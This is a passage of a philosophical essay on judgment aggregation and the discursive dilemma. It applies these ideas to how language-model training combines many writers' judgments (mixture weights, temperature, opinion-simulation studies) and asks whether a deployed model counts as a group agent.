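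Other solutions are simpler but have greater drawbacks. A group can let one person decide, which guarantees consistency if that person is consistent but abandons equal treatment of voters. List and Pettit think many companies do a milder version of this by relying on directors to keep the company's position coherent, though shareholders can revolt.

A group can also require more than a bare majority. With k questions, requiring more than (k − 1)/k of the voters to accept a proposition rules out contradictions. For example, if more than two thirds of voters accept each of three propositions, fewer than a third reject any one of them, so at least one voter accepts all three. Her judgments are consistent, so the group's are too. But under this rule the group may reach no judgment at all. With three judges, "more than two thirds" means all of them, and the judges in the table don't agree unanimously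 on anything.

A group's majority judgments are consistent if an odd number of voters can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side and those who say no are all on the other. The voter in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group's judgments are the same as hers. Discussion may bring a group closer to this pattern, but it isn't guaranteed to. The judges in the table can't line up this way, because each of the three disagrees with the other two on one question and would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

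Porello keeps majority voting but changes the logic by distinguishing two meanings of "and". In one, a group accepts "p and q" if a majority accepts p and another majority, possibly of different people, accepts q. In the other, a single majority must accept both. The court can then accept "p and q" in the looser sense and reject it in the stricter one without contradiction. But the group reasons by different rules than its members do, and people who deal with it can't draw the ordinary conclusions from what it tells them.

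### How often groups face the dilemma

The best evidence comes from the US Supreme Court, whose justices publish their reasons. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports that Hitt searched the court's decisions from 1946 to 2010 and identified 146 dilemmas, a little more than two a year. The count depends on how a dilemma is defined. The paper uses the term "fuzzy" dilemmas for cases in which a majority agrees on the result but no reason for it has majority support. These cases leave a gap in the court's reasoning but don't contradict it. Hitt's method also relied on signs such as the lack of a majority opinion, so it may have missed some cases.

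There is very little data from outside courts. Liu and Xia note that many of the groups that combine judgments this way meet privately and infrequently. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, adds that people outside courts seem to prefer to talk until they reach a consensus, not always by fair means, rather than state their opinions and combine them. The dilemma may therefore be rare partly because groups avoid the votes that would reveal it.

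Suppose each voter is equally likely to accept both p and q, only p, only q, or neither. Three voters can then vote in 64 ways, and six of these (about 9 percent) produce the dilemma, in which majorities accept p and accept q but reject "p and q". The chance approaches one in four as the number of voters grows. In a large group, each premise has about an even chance of winning a majority, so both win about a quarter of the time, while "p and q" almost always loses because only about a quarter of the voters accept it.

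Opinion in real groups is rarely so evenly spread. Liu and Xia allow voters' leanings to be related in any way, as long as the chance variation in their votes is independent. They prove that the probability of a dilemma depends on these leanings and on the voting rule. It can be zero, or, as the group grows, it can shrink exponentially, shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size, or not shrink at all.

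Two of their examples show that whether a large group contradicts itself depends on how opinion is distributed. If 64 percent of people accept both p and q, and the rest are spread evenly over the other three positions, a large group will almost never face the dilemma, because the same majority accepts p, q and "p and q". If instead 32 percent accept both, 32 percent only p, 32 percent only q and 4 percent neither, each premise has 64 percent support but "p and q" has only 32 percent, and a large group is almost certain to contradict itself. Adding people makes the result more predictable but not necessarily more consistent, which matters for language models because they draw on the views of millions.

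### Whether the group has a view of its own

List and Pettit use the dilemma to argue that group agents are more than their members. To act as an agent, a group needs consistent and reasonably complete judgments on the questions it acts on. A company can't both build a factory because demand is rising and cut its prices because demand is falling. The theorem shows that no procedure that treats all members equally and all propositions the same way can guarantee such judgments for every pattern of votes. A group that reliably keeps its judgments consistent must therefore be prepared to overrule most of its members, or even all of them, as in the pay case.

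So we can't work out a group's judgment on a question just from its members' judgments on that question. When two of the three judges accept p, the court accepts p under some of the procedures above and rejects it under others. The group's judgments still depend on its members' judgments, but the relation holds between whole sets of judgments rather than question by question. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* quotes a passage from List and Pettit's 2011 book that cites "the lack of an easy translation of group-level attitudes into individual-level ones" as a reason to regard group agents as real in their own right.

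It follows from the theorem that a group's attitudes can't be worked out question by question from its members' attitudes. It is more doubtful that this gives the group a mind of its own, because plain majority voting can also produce a combination of views that no member holds. Kornhauser and Sager imagine three judges with different theories of free speech who rule on three laws. By majority, they uphold a ban on misleading advertisements and strike down limits on leaflets and on corporate campaigning. None of the three would have decided all the cases that way, but the court's position is just the result of counting votes. So a group needs more than a combination of views that no member holds to have a separate point of view.

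Individualists can explain the harder cases in a similar way. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig suggests that members have conditional intentions, such as intending to support a proposal if a majority votes for it. In the pay case, each worker rejects the sacrifice but also intends to accept whatever the agreed procedure produces. Anyone who knows the votes and the rule can then work out what the company will do, without assuming that the company itself thinks.

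*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* examines how later judges treat the Supreme Court's dilemmas, using 14 cases in which a majority agreed on a legal ground for the decision but not on the reasoning behind that ground. The paper argues that judges who credit the Court with a coherent mind of its own should give the ground and the lead opinion's reasoning equal authority. GPT-5 classified later citations as positive, negative or neutral. The majority's ground fared better than the lead opinion's reasoning in nine cases, worse in three and the same in two. The paper concludes that judges follow what a majority of the justices agreed on, and that the dilemma gives no reason to believe in group minds.

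The difference and the sample were both small. The Supreme Court is also an odd test of the argument, because List and Pettit are writing about groups that keep their judgments consistent, and the court publishes its justices' conflicting opinions without having to reconcile them. The result supports the claim that this court often leaves its reasoning incomplete more than it supports the claim that no group has a view of its own.

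The argument for a group's own point of view is strongest when members check provisional results and revise them. If a group votes only on premises, Ludwig's explanation works well, because the rule and the ballots determine every result. But when judges notice that their votes conflict, the ballots don't determine which to give up. The judges have to ask what the court can consistently maintain given what it has already accepted, and a judge may end up defending an answer she voted against. Individual people still do all the reasoning, but from the court's point of view, and the court's earlier judgments help to explain their conclusions.

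## How training combines many people's judgments

Courts and companies combine their members' judgments by voting, talking and following rules. Training a language model also turns many people's judgments into one system's answers, but without a meeting or a vote. For a base model that has learned its training text perfectly, a short formula describes how this happens and how closely it resembles voting.

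### A weighted average of contributors

Let x be the text so far, such as a question, and y a possible continuation. In pretraining, the penalty at each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. On average this penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. An ideally trained base model therefore gives y the probability with which y follows x in its training text. Many contributors might have written x, so that probability is a sum over them:

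p(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) pᵢ(y | x)

Here pᵢ(y | x) is the probability that contributor i continues x with y, and wᵢ(x) is the probability that contributor i wrote x. The weights add up to one, so the model's output is a weighted average of its contributors' outputs, which statisticians call a mixture. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start from a similar formula and point out that developers train a model to mimic a group of people rather than one person.

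Bayes's rule gives the weights:

wᵢ(x) = sᵢ pᵢ(x) / Σⱼ sⱼ pⱼ(x)

where sᵢ is contributor i's share of the training text and pᵢ(x) is how often x comes up in what she writes. Weight therefore goes by amount of text, not by head. A blogger who has written a million words about a tax counts a thousand times as much, on that tax, as someone who has written a thousand, and a person who has never written about it doesn't count at all. This breaks List and Pettit's requirement that a procedure treat voters alike, since the model's answers would change if the blogger and the occasional writer swapped opinions.

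The context also shifts the weights. If x is in Portuguese, nearly all the weight goes to people who write in Portuguese, and a line of legal jargon raises the weight of lawyers. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchy in which a model narrows down the language of a text, then its genre, its author and the author's attitude. In one experiment, half the training sequences mentioned a Mr. Dursley and the other half a Mr. Wonka, among filler words. A trained network could not confidently predict the name after the first "Mr.", but after one occurrence it predicted the same name again with high confidence. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues had proposed the general idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), which treats prompting as a way to indicate which hidden source the model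 should continue.

Suppose each training sequence records the flips of one coin, which represents a contributor. Half the coins land heads 20 percent of the time, and the other half land heads 80 percent of the time. Before the first flip, the ideal prediction is 50 percent heads. After one head, the odds are four to one that this is an 80 percent coin, so the prediction rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent. After two heads, it is 76 percent.

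Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained small networks on biased coins and on more complicated artificial sources, then measured how far they fell short of the ideal mixture. They trained one network on two coins, which land heads 20 and 80 percent of the time, and another on coins of every bias. Over 256 flips of one of the two coins, the first network's total penalty was 2.293 bits lower than the second's (a bit is the penalty for predicting a fair coin flip), compared with a difference of 2.290 bits for ideal predictors. In another test they mixed three families of sources in equal parts without labeling them. After four tokens, their four-layer networks were within about 0.005 bits of the ideal mixture.

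The networks even made the same mistakes as the mixture. When Feder and Urbanke tested them on a source unlike any in training, the network's excess penalty was 2.309 bits per token, close to the 2.299 of an ideal predictor that knew only the training sources.

This is good evidence that predicting tokens leads networks towards the mixture, but it all comes from small networks and artificial data. When a source's structure was hidden, two-layer networks did slightly worse than an ideal predictor that ignored the structure, and only eight-layer networks with more training came close to the ideal. Human writing has far more hidden structure, and nobody can compute the ideal mixture for it, so we don't know how close a real base model comes.

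The formula also doesn't fully determine how a model answers. Most long passages occur only once, and for a question that nobody has put in those words before, there is no frequency to match, so the answer depends on how the network generalizes.

The formula also holds if i stands for a website, a decade or a mood instead of a person. One novelist's collected works are a mixture of her early and late books, so a model trained only on them would be a mixture too. Being a mixture is therefore no evidence that a model is collective. But when the text comes from many people, the formula describes how their judgments enter the model.

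### Two claims and a contradiction

As an idealized example, suppose a city is debating whether to build a tram line (P) and whether to freeze taxes (Q). The example assumes a perfectly trained base model, contributors who answer every question according to consistent views, and the same weights for each question at the start of a conversation.

| Contributors | Share of text | P (tram) | Q (tax freeze) | P and Q |
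|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 30% | yes | yes | yes |
| Accept only P | 35% | yes | no | no |
| Accept only Q | 35% | no | yes | no |
| Model's probability of "yes" | | 65% | 65% | 30% |

If a user asks the three questions in separate conversations and the model always gives its most likely answer, it recommends the tram, recommends the tax freeze and advises against doing both. The judges' votes in the builder's case formed the same pattern, with votes in place of shares of text.

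The model may instead pick each answer at random according to its probabilities. The three answers are then independent, and four combinations are consistent:

- yes to everything: 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.30 = 12.7%
- yes to P only: 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.70 = 15.9%
- yes to Q only: also 15.9%
- no to everything: 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.70 = 8.6%

These add up to about 53 percent, so the user gets inconsistent answers about 47 percent of the time. In 30 percent of cases she gets the judges' contradiction. In the other 17 percent the model accepts "P and Q" but rejects P, Q or both. Majority voting can never produce this result, because any majority that accepts "P and Q" also accepts each claim separately. One of the consistent sets, "no to everything", matches no contributor's views.

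The probabilities themselves are coherent. One person could be 65 percent confident of P, 65 percent confident of Q and 30 percent confident of both without contradicting herself. Averaging several people's coherent degrees of confidence always gives a coherent result if each person's weight stays the same from question to question. List and Pettit's theorem is about yes-or-no judgments, and here too the contradiction appears only when the model has to give a plain answer. In real text, however, the weights vary. If enthusiasts for both policies write most of the text about whether the city can afford both, "P and Q" could come out more probable than P alone, which is incoherent even as a degree of confidence.

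The percentages also measure what people write, not what is true. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives the example of a model that would confidently assert that the Earth is flat in roughly a tenth of conversations, because it matches a population in which some people believe this. *Express Your Doubts* adds that random sampling represents people poorly even when every opinion is legitimate, because each user sees one answer and no sign of the others.

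Suppose the user asks all her questions in one conversation. The model's first answer, yes to P, becomes part of the context for the second question. Contributors who accept only Q wouldn't have written that answer, so their weight drops to zero. Contributors who accept P wrote 65 percent of the text, and those who accept both P and Q wrote 30 percent, so the probability of Q falls from 65 percent to 30/65, or 46 percent. The most likely answer to both Q and "P and Q" is now no. The user gets a consistent recommendation for the tram and against the tax freeze. If she asks about taxes first, she gets the opposite recommendation, which is also consistent. Order matters in the same way for groups that let earlier decisions bind later ones, but here the user sets the agenda, probably without knowing it.

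Random sampling within one conversation also gives consistent answers. The model accepts both policies 30 percent of the time, only the tram 35 percent and only the tax freeze 35 percent. This has the same effect as choosing one contributor at random, with odds proportional to how much text each contributed, and letting her answer every question. The answers are consistent for the same reason that a group's decisions are consistent when one consistent person makes them all.

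The narrowing is weaker in text that looks like a forum thread, where the next reply may come from someone else. It also ends with the conversation. A court's rulings still constrain it in the next case, but a base model starts each conversation with its original weights. (Post-training changes this to some extent by fixing one persona for all of them.)

### Favoring the likeliest answer

Developers and users can set a number called the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favors its more probable tokens. At a temperature of 1, the model samples according to its probabilities. At a lower temperature T, the usual method raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A 65 percent answer then comes up 78 percent of the time at T = 0.5, 92 percent at T = 0.25, and practically always near zero. Lowering the temperature this far leaves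 the contributors' weights unchanged but almost removes the views of the other 35 percent from the output.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows why combining judgments can help. In its setup, several experts label the same inputs, each expert is equally likely to have supplied any given label, and a reward measures how good each label is. A model that imitates the labels perfectly learns the average of the experts. Its expected reward is the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best expert. The paper proves that lowering the temperature can change this. If always choosing the most likely answer earns more than the best expert does, then so does sampling at any sufficiently low temperature.

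Suppose two chess players face the same position. Each finds the right move 40 percent of the time, but the first otherwise loses her queen and the second otherwise loses a rook. A model trained equally on both players' moves learns their average, which gives the right move 40 percent and each blunder 30 percent. At a temperature of 1 the model plays no better than they do, but near zero it almost always plays the right move, because that is now the most likely one.

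Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, which is a little loose. The right move has only 40 percent support, and it would have received no votes if each player had voted for the move she was most likely to make. The model wins by combining the players' smaller chances of making the right move, which such a vote would not have counted.

To test the theorem, Zhang and colleagues trained three networks on human games from the chess site Lichess, using players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training data contained only the written moves and the results, not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 networks reached ratings of around 1500, well above those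 of any player in their training data. At a temperature of 1, they did not exceed the ratings of the players they were trained on. The 1500 network did not do so at any temperature.

Most of the gain came from a few positions. In games played by the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players usually play sensibly but make different blunders.

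The third network's failure probably has to do with a lack of diversity. In common positions, players rated up to 1500 varied less in their moves than players rated up to 1000. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that random errors alone don't explain the difference between a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. Averaging doesn't remove a weakness that most players share. With only three networks, this explanation remains a hypothesis, although Zhang and colleagues saw the same dependence on diversity in a simpler artificial task.

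Abreu, Zhang and others later examined cases in which the experts differ in what they know. They invented a world of fictional people and places, gave simulated experts partly false beliefs about it, and trained a small language model on paragraphs produced by those experts. With 100 experts who each had only 20 percent of the facts right, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. Because the experts' errors were scattered, the true answer was usually more common than any single false one.

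Many people share the same misconceptions, so their errors often coincide. A model can still do well if the contributors who know a subject write more about it, because then wᵢ(x) is largest for the people most worth imitating. Abreu and colleagues proved that a model trained on two experts can outdo both only if, on the whole, the expert who writes more on a question is also the better judge of it. In their experiments, a model trained on experts who each had as little as 1 percent of the facts right could be nearly perfect, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew.

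The experiment most relevant to group agency used questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know where a woman was born and another who governs that town, but nobody knows who governs her birthplace. A larger model answered 34 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing strategy. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60 percent correctly. Those answers combined premises from different contributors, much as a group that votes on premises can reach a conclusion that none of its members had reached.

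These results are about facts and chess moves, where there is a right answer and people's errors can scatter around it. On questions about a tram line or the ethics of eating meat, disagreement may not be error, and the people who write most may be those who feel most strongly. Sampling at a low temperature, which removes blunders in chess, can't separate error from disagreement, so it also removes the minority's view on a political question.

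### Whether the answers resemble a population's

If a model is a mixture of people, its answers to one question asked many times should vary roughly as people's answers do. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 4,407 short statements, from plain facts to aphorisms. They recruited 2,046 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person rated 50 statements, saying whether they agreed and whether they thought most other people would. The researchers put the same questions to 35 models and treated each model as a population. If a model answered yes with a probability of 90 percent, they counted 90 percent of its population as agreeing.

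They then scored how far each statement was common sense within a population. A statement scores high if nearly everyone gives the same answer and nearly everyone correctly predicts the majority's answer. The score is the square root of the product of a measure of agreement and a measure of how accurate the predictions are. For example, 86 percent of the human raters agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 95 percent predicted that others would, giving a score of 83 percent. In GPT-3.5's imaginary population, 95 percent agreed but only 40 percent expected others to, giving a score of 60 percent.

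Across all the statements, the best models' scores had a correlation of .43 with the human scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. GPT-3.5 reached .33, but the newer GPT-4o reached only .13. Scores from two random halves of the human raters had a correlation of .60 with each other. This comparison favors the models, because their scores were compared with those of the full sample, while each half had only about a dozen ratings per statement.

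The models' contributors are not the same people as American Mechanical Turk workers, so a low correlation doesn't prove that the models misrepresent their contributors. Many models also gave probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent where people were divided, which is more telling. Nguyen and colleagues suspect the cause is post-training, which tends to concentrate a model's output on single, highly rewarded answers.

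In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), Dai Li, Linzhuo Li and Huilian Sophie Qiu took two multiple-choice questions, on abortion and on unauthorized immigrants, from a 2020 survey of American voters. (*Das Man* is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" in "they say".) The researchers then described 395 subgroups of respondents, such as Hispanic Catholic men with graduate degrees, to GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer.

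In a real survey, the share of women who hold an opinion is the weighted average of the shares among Catholic women, Jewish women and so on. The models' answers about abortion did not follow this rule. When Li and colleagues described respondents by sex, race and education, or by fewer traits, GPT-4 and the largest Llama mostly chose the answer that a woman should always be able to get an abortion. When the researchers added religion and summed over all the subgroups, the most common answer became that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. In the survey itself, about half the respondents chose the first answer and fewer than a quarter chose the second.

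Li and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't contain a sample of individuals who can be grouped in different ways. This is a sound warning against replacing surveys with models, but even a perfect mixture of individuals could fail their test. Such a mixture weights contributors by how likely they are to have written the context, not by how many people like them live in the country. People who mention their religion when they discuss abortion are not a random sample of believers, so a prompt that names a religion gives extra weight to believers to whom their religion matters. The subgroups' answers therefore need not add up to the whole group's.

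The models also underrepresented minority opinions within subgroups. Li and colleagues counted the subgroups in which more than 95 percent gave the same answer. On abortion, 40 percent of subgroups in the survey were this uniform, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4 and the largest Llama. On immigration, the figures were 30 percent in the survey and nearly 100 percent for GPT-4 and the two larger Llamas. The real contrast is probably greater, because the survey had only about 6,500 respondents, or 16 per subgroup on average, and a subgroup with a single respondent is unanimous by definition. The smallest Llama, which was also less accurate, underrepresented minority opinions less.

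The three researchers propose an "accuracy-optimization hypothesis" to explain this. If 60 percent of a group hold one view and 40 percent another, someone who guesses in those proportions will match a randomly chosen member 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Someone who always gives the majority view will match 60 percent of the time. A system trained to be right as often as possible should therefore always give the majority view.

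The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't describe pretraining, where the penalty depends on the probability a network assigns, not on a single guess. With the same 60–40 split, the average penalty is 0.97 bits for a network that gives the majority view 60 percent and 2.67 bits for one that gives it 99 percent, so pretraining discourages flattening. Post-training, which rewards whole answers, is a likelier cause, and the models in both studies had been through it. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that other researchers have also found models' probabilities to be much more concentrated than human opinion.

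A model's weights can retain information about a minority opinion that no longer appears in its answers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* has models directly state the percentage of people who hold each opinion, because earlier research had found that these estimates match surveys better than the models' token probabilities do. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions and finds that they have different strengths in simulating opinion. Emulating a population means collecting many individual replies from a model and adding them up, as a pollster would. An assistant that always supports abortion rights may be useless for this but still give a good estimate of how many Americans don't support them.

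### Combining that happened before training

The mixture formula treats contributors as separate sources that training averages. In *Generative Emergent Communication*, Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the combining happens in language itself, before training. They want to explain how a system that has never seen or touched anything can encode so much knowledge of the physical world. Under their collective world model hypothesis, each person builds an internal model of their surroundings by perceiving and acting, and people adjust their words as they talk until the shared language reflects what they have jointly found out. A language model, on this account, then reconstructs the structure of that shared knowledge from text.

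Their main example is a naming game. Two players look at the same object, and the speaker names it. The listener compares how well the speaker's name and her own current name fit what she perceives. If the speaker's name fits at least as well, she accepts it. If it fits half as well, she accepts it half the time. The players then swap roles. Neither player has access to the other's perceptions, yet Taniguchi and others had already proved that this exchange carries out a standard statistical algorithm (Metropolis–Hastings), which draws names in proportion to how well they account for both players' perceptions together. In this limited setting, conversation combines evidence in a way that no single player could.

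The hypothesis has some support. In a 2023 laboratory study that Taniguchi and colleagues cite, the game's rule predicted fairly well how often people accepted a partner's name for an object. Language models also encode real relations between things. In a well-known early example, subtracting the numbers that represent "UK" from those for "London" and adding those for "France" gives roughly the numbers for "Paris". But many other theories also predict that a system trained on text about capitals will learn which city belongs to which country. Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence "remains limited" and that it is an open question whether ordinary conversation across a whole society works like the game.

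If this hypothesis is right, a model's knowledge is collective in a stronger sense than an average of opinions, because people had already tested their words against one another's experience. Taniguchi and colleagues compare a body of text to a "fossil record" of a society's attempts to understand the world, and a model that learns from such a record may recover the results of that testing without repeating it. The hypothesis explains how a model could acquire something like a group's beliefs, but not a group's goals.

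## Whether a language model is a group agent

Training may give a language model something like a group's beliefs. To be a group agent, the model would also need to have goals and act on them, and the agent doing so would have to be a group. Nobody seems to have defended the full case for calling a language model a group agent in print, so the argument below combines claims that different people have made separately.

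1. Anything that has beliefs and goals, or states that work like them, and acts on them is an agent.
2. A deployed language model, meaning one that people have put to use, has such states and acts on them.
3. The judgments of many people together, and not those of any one person, fix its beliefs and goals.
4. An agent whose beliefs and goals many people fix in this way is a group agent.

If all four premises are true, a deployed language model is a group agent.

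Premise 1 summarizes List's definition of agency, and researchers who describe models as distilled crowdsourcing accept something close to premise 3. Taniguchi and colleagues come nearest to the conclusion, but a collective world model, however accurate, has no desires. Premise 4 has no well-known defender, and List's work contains the main objection to it.

### Whether a deployed model is an agent

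Premise 2 is easy to defend under List and Pettit's definition of agency. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) observes that many AI systems readily meet this definition, since engineers who train systems by reward already describe them in terms of states, actions and an environment. The definition doesn't require anything like human values, so a program that plans a robot arm's movements from images and instructions would qualify.

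In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the far more ambitious claim that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and so believes them. They add that answering is an action, that actions involve intentions, and that intentions involve goals.

Most of these steps are plausible, so the dispute is mainly about whether ChatGPT really answers questions. A sceptic can say that it only prints sentences that contain the answers, as an almanac does. But Cappelen and Dever describe ChatGPT doing things that an almanac can't. For example, if it names the wrong author for a book and the user corrects it, it acknowledges the mistake and changes its answer.

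*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that models have the agency people attribute to them. It considers a proposal by Grindrod, who applies Ruth Millikan's theory that words have meaning when they perform their function by mapping onto states of affairs. A model's words could have meaning in this sense, but the theory is neutral on whether the model does the mapping intentionally, so it can't show that the model has a mind. This is a good objection to inferring a mind from meaningful words. It is a weaker objection to premise 2, because List requires only states that function as beliefs and goals.

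Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, use a stricter standard drawn from living things. Their model agent is a bacterium swimming towards sugar, which meets three conditions:

- **Individuality.** The bacterium continually produces its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.
- **Normativity.** Because it has to keep itself going, some things are good for it and others bad. Sugar feeds it and poison breaks it down.
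- **Interactional asymmetry.** The bacterium is the source of what it does. A hospital patient whom a nurse turns over in bed benefits from the movement, but he hasn't acted.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT clearly fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third. Engineers build and maintain it, and answering questions doesn't change it. Its goals come from a measure of error that people chose, and nothing is at stake for it. It also does nothing until it receives a prompt. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

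Barandiaran and Almendros conceded that philosophers who define the mind by how it processes information can comfortably count language models as agents. They also conceded that engineers can make a model less passive by adding external memory, planning, self-checking, tools and cooperation with other models. But they thought it too early to say whether such systems could even behave as if they were agents, because models still scored far below people on tests of long tasks. They expected errors to accumulate. For example, a robot cook could follow a recipe with 98 percent accuracy and still put the cake in the fridge.

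That doubt is out of date, because models in 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Suppose a system gets each step right 98 percent of the time and never notices a mistake. It will complete 100 steps without an error only about 13 percent of the time, and 500 steps almost never. A model that succeeds at such tasks must make far fewer errors or repair them as it goes. Programming agents often repair errors by running their code, reading the error message and trying again. List and Pettit's robot does something similar when it finds a fallen cylinder and sets it upright. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model never realizes its mistake unless someone prompts it, but in these cases the prompt is a failed test that the model chose to run.

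The objection that models only react is therefore much weaker now. A person usually still assigns the task, but employers assign tasks to employees too. However, a model that works all night still doesn't produce its own parts or have anything to lose. If agency requires these other two conditions, the models of 2026 aren't agents either.

But the cylinder robot doesn't meet those conditions either, so Barandiaran and Almendros are rejecting premise 1. Their standard also causes a particular problem for the collective view, because a company arguably comes closer to the bacterium than a language model does. A company replaces its own staff, has to earn enough to pay them and goes bankrupt if it can't. A defender of the distilled-collective thesis therefore has good reason to keep List's definition, since under the stricter one a company might be an agent while a language model is not.

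### Whose judgments fix its beliefs and goals

Premise 3 is fairly accurate for beliefs. No employee of an AI company could write down all that a model has learned about Basque grammar and carburetors. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026), a paper on how models may influence the way people speak, describes a model's output as "population-derived, algorithmically transformed". The developer's staff design the transformation by deciding which pages are worth including and what to reward in post-training.

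Goals depend much more on that staff. Barandiaran and Almendros describe one technique, Constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles and a model uses them to criticize and revise its own answers. The developer trains the model on the revised answers. A second model, trained on the same principles, then judges further answers, and the developer rewards the ones it rates higher. In this way, the judgments of a few writers can shape the assistant's conduct without any human rater comparing answers.

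*A Practice Auditing Framework for Large Language Model Use* (Zhao, Li and Zhang, 2026) lists nine things that jointly determine a model's output: the training text, the network's design, reinforcement learning, human feedback, the system prompt, the user's prompt, other material in the context, the platform's rules and the sampling method. Only the training text and the human feedback routinely carry the judgments of large numbers of people. When a user tells an agent to find the cheapest flight to Lisbon, the agent's goal during that task comes from her alone.

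A defender can correctly reply that unequal influence doesn't disqualify a group, since premise 3 requires only that no one person fixes everything. A company's directors have far more say than its cleaners, and the company may still be a group agent. But the reply changes which group we are talking about. Contributors supply most of what a model believes, while its general goals come largely from a few hundred or thousand people who work for one company and already have a chain of command. If their judgments make the model a group agent, the group looks more like the company's staff than the writing public.

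### A child and her village

Suppose a village raises an orphan. The baker teaches her arithmetic, the priest teaches her right and wrong, and the neighbors argue about politics in front of her. The villagers' combined judgments, rather than any one person's, fix her beliefs and goals. Premise 4 therefore implies that she is a group agent. But she is obviously one girl, so the premise is false as it stands.

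A defender might say that the villagers don't fix her attitudes, because she can check what they tell her. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan draws a related contrast between an infant, who learns language by interacting with a community and the world they share, and a language model, which learns the statistics of text. The defender could then restrict premise 4 to agents whose attitudes come only from other people's judgments.

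The restriction doesn't work, because the girl would still be one person if she had grown up locked in a library and learned everything from books. It may also exclude the models that the defender wants to include. Developers now train models partly on problems whose solutions a computer can check, for example by testing whether a program runs, and the result of such a check isn't anybody's opinion.

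The girl differs from a company in three ways that also apply to a language model.

| | Did these people organize or join it? | Do they take part in what it does? | Does it change when they change their minds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company and its staff | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they act on the change |
| A child and the villagers | No | No | Only if they persuade her |
| A model and its contributors | No | No | Only if a developer retrains it |

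Whether members chose to join probably matters least. Most people never chose to join the state they live in, and List counts states as group agents. A survey article, also called *Group Agency*, notes that most scholars think a group agent needs a group intention, but that List and Pettit allow exceptions. For instance, an organizer might hire hundreds of couriers who carry sealed envelopes and know nothing about the plan they serve. Together they could pursue a goal and respond to setbacks, although none of them meant to form a group. A defender could say that developers have enlisted contributors in much the same way, without their knowledge.

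The couriers, however, carry the envelopes, so the plan stops if they all stay at home. Today's models, by contrast, would go on answering questions even if all their contributors stopped writing tomorrow. List makes this contrast too, noting that an AI system in operation may need little or no human input.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* offers a way to make the difference precise. It counts a group as a collective agent when treating the group's joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behavior. Contributors spend their days posting about football, recipes and their landlords, and no common goal would help anyone predict what they'll post next. Someone who attributes goals to a language model may well predict what the model does, but this is evidence that the model is an agent, not that its contributors are. (The paper's own concern is that several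 simple AI agents might inadvertently form a collective agent with goals that none of them has. A team of models working together is a much better candidate for a group agent than the contributors to any one of them.)

The model's independence from its contributors' current opinions is harder to assess, because developers keep releasing new models trained on newer text. A defender of the group-agent view could treat the series of models as one agent that follows public opinion after a delay. Parliaments also respond to voters mainly at elections, and few people would say a parliament stops being a group agent between elections.

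But a parliament's members are its legislators, who can change their minds and their votes at any time. Retraining a model doesn't replace a contributor's old opinions with her new ones. If she wrote 100,000 words against a tax before changing her mind, and has since written 1,000 words in favor of it, both may be in the next training set. Her old view would then outweigh her new one by a hundred to one. So even the series of models follows what people have written over the years rather than what they now think.

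By List's distinction, the people who wrote a language model's training text helped cause the model to be as it is, but they don't constitute it. A defender of the view that the model is a group agent could count contributors only as they were when they wrote. The model's attitudes then couldn't have been different, with the training procedure held fixed, unless something in the text had been different. But a photograph depends in the same way on the face in front of the camera, and the face doesn't constitute the photograph.

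List also explains why the case for group agents needs an impossibility theorem and the case for AI agents doesn't. A group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes, which raises the suspicion that the group is nothing more than its members, and the theorem rebuts that suspicion. A model's attitudes don't depend on anyone's present attitudes in this way, so the suspicion doesn't arise. Anyone who argues that a language model is a group agent therefore doesn't need List and Pettit's best argument to show that the model is distinct from the people behind it, but still has to show that those people are its members.

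### An empty company and the common law

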